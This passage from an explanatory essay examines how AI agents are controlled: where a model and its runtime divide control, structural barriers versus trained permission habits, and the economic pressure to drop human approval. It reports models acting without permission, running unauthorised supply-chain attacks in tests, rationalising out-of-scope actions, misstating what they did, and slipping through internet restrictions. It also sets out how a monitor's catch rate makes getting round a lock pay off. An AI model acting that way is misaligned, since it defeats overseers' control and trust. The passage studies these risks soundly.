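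Stronger forecasters could also make other people's agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models used as planning tools would make agents' abilities grow faster once agents arrived. It considers whether researchers should therefore speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that agents would have less planning ability to draw on when they arrived. Language-model agents are already in wide use, so it is too late to follow that advice for them. But the concern still applies to a forecaster much better than today's models. If its developers released it, every agent that could query it might improve at once. They could limit this by running the forecaster on their own computers and checking who queried it and how often, though a patient user could disguise an agent's queries as a board's.

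### Where control lies

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the typical language-model agent as two parts joined by a narrow channel. A learned model writes text. Ordinary software, called the runtime, turns some of that text into actions, stores the agent's memory, enforces permissions and controls when to retry or stop. The paper names the boundary between them after Descartes' separation of mind and body, and compares three kinds of system by which side is in control. The table applies this comparison to the utility's valves.

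| | Bounded service | Cartesian agent | Integrated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects a valve movement | Engineers, after advice from the model | The model, in a command that the runtime checks | The model |
| Where the rule for stopping is | With the engineers | In the runtime's code | In the model's parameters |
| What an auditor can inspect | The advice and the decision | The commands and the rules | Mainly the system's behaviour |

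Scientist AI and Drexler's services are bounded services in this scheme. The paper says that keeping control outside the model makes it easier to log and restrict what the system does, but also creates weaknesses. The model can use only what the runtime translates into text, and small changes in the runtime's wording can greatly change the model's behaviour. A model may therefore seem less capable than it is until someone improves the software around it, so a forecaster's poor performance in the loop today is weak evidence about what it could do after a programmer rewrites the loop.

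The boundary between model and runtime doesn't depend on how developers trained the model, since even one trained by reinforcement learning can send every command through a strict runtime. But when developers reward a model for completing long tasks with tools, it learns which tool to pick, when to stop and how to recover from a failure. The runtime may then control less of what happens, even if its diagram looks the same. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that control will keep moving to the model unless people deliberately resist it. The paper bases this forecast on incentives and recent training methods, and doesn't measure how fast control is moving.

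Most of these functions could move into the model without ending the board's control. For example, the board would lose little control if the model learned when to retry a failed search. The crucial function is the check that prevents the executor from acting on unapproved plans, and this can stay outside the model however the model chooses its plans.

### A barrier or a habit

Permission can be enforced by a structural barrier or a trained habit. With a barrier, the planner has no password for the valves, and the executor ignores any command without the board's signature. With a habit, the planner has the password but is trained to ask before using it. Many current agents rely heavily on habit because their users want them to switch freely between websites, files and programs.

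A model's habit of asking before it acts can be unreliable. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe, and was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that OpenAI had designed the model to handle more complex tasks without human help.

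Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. In an invented example of how this trade-off could arise, an agent meets a locked database. If it stops to ask, its task counts as unfinished and it scores nothing. If it gets round the lock, it gains 1 point when undetected and loses 1 when a monitor catches it. With a monitor that catches 30 per cent of such cases, going round the lock scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, so training favours it. Raising the penalty to 3 points makes the average −0.2, but the agent may then also learn to stop at obstacles it was allowed to pass.

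GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release in September, also exceeded its limits in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, the model continued even though its instructions prohibited anything not listed as in scope. It sometimes noted in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

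The institute's tests show that a more capable model can be worse at keeping to its instructions. The percentages don't estimate how often customers would see such behaviour, because the institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists "Obeying Restrictions" under alignment, with tests of whether the model respects warnings and automatic review. OpenAI therefore measures respect for permissions partly as a property of the model.

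Barriers can also fail. Mint reports that an agent in training at OpenAI used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and OpenAI paused training on its most capable models. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company resumed training only after cutting off those models' internet access.

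Engineers can test a barrier without knowing the model's goals, and a barrier doesn't weaken when a task becomes difficult. However, it blocks only the routes that somebody thought to close. An agent with a habit of asking permission might ask about an action that no engineer had foreseen. The barrier and the habit also protect each other. If each attempt to get past a barrier has one chance in 1,000 of finding a gap, an agent that makes 200 attempts has an 18 per cent chance of getting through. An agent with the habit of asking would make fewer attempts, which lowers that chance.

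A forecaster that only answers questions is easier to contain than an agent, because it doesn't need passwords, a browser or a way to spend money. OpenAI could give its customers the same protection by cutting off an agent's internet access, but they would lose much of what they pay for.

### The pressure to drop the barrier

Gwern explains the economic pressure with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As one step in a process gets faster, the remaining steps take up more of the total time and limit any further gain. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to decide, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole decision. The invented figures below show how much faster a job would finish without the wait for permission.

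| Job | Machine's work | Wait for permission | Physical work | Gain from dropping permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair by a slower AI | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | None | 1.5 times as fast |
| Software repair by a faster AI | 1 minute | 10 minutes | None | 11 times as fast |
| New pumping station | 1 day | 14 days | 730 days | 1.02 times as fast |

The pressure grows as AI gets faster in software, but hardly at all for the pumping station, because the builders would still need two years. Permission there also costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. If a plan has a 2 per cent chance of doing £50 million of damage, and the board would catch half of the harmful plans, its vote prevents an expected £500,000 of damage. A routine software change might have one chance in 1,000 of causing £1,000 of damage. A reviewer who caught 14 per cent of bad changes, about the rate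 among Anthropic's testers, would save 14 pence per change on average, less than the reviewer's time costs.

Companies are mostly selling to the first kind of customer. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as a system that would let people stop using a mouse and keyboard if they wished. Anthropic moved in the same direction by making automatic review the default in Claude Code. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It), published alongside Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them and it makes business sense. It adds that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers intend this.

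Gwern also expects people to become less useful as reviewers. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, people at first chose most of the moves and later picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes were deciding more and more of the games. An engineer who checks valve settings could become less useful in the same way. This is less likely for the board's judgement of how bad an outage would be, because the people of a district may disagree about what they want from their water company, whereas chess players all want to win.

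Some decisions must be made too quickly for a system to ask permission. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless car that must avoid an accident in a split second. People can only set limits on such systems in advance, as with a proof-based specification. Many of the decisions with the largest consequences are slower. A drug still has to go through trials after a machine proposes it, and a new law needs a vote. A two-week delay in such cases may do little harm, unless a rival could use the time to get a patent first or win a war.

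Companies also face some pressure to limit what agents do. OpenAI dropped a nearly finished product because the model didn't keep to its scope well enough, and businesses have their own reasons to avoid an agent that uses services they haven't authorised. But Bloomberg reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later, while competing with Anthropic for business customers. A company may also ignore harm to other people, such as the hospital's loss of pressure, unless the law makes it pay. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the spread of agents, but expects the pressure towards them to remain.

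A utility that wanted to keep its permission step could make the step inconvenient to remove. It could buy the forecaster from one company, have another maintain the valve controls, and keep the two systems on unconnected networks. Turning the forecaster into an agent would then require new wiring and the consent of both companies, which would give the utility's board and regulator time to object.
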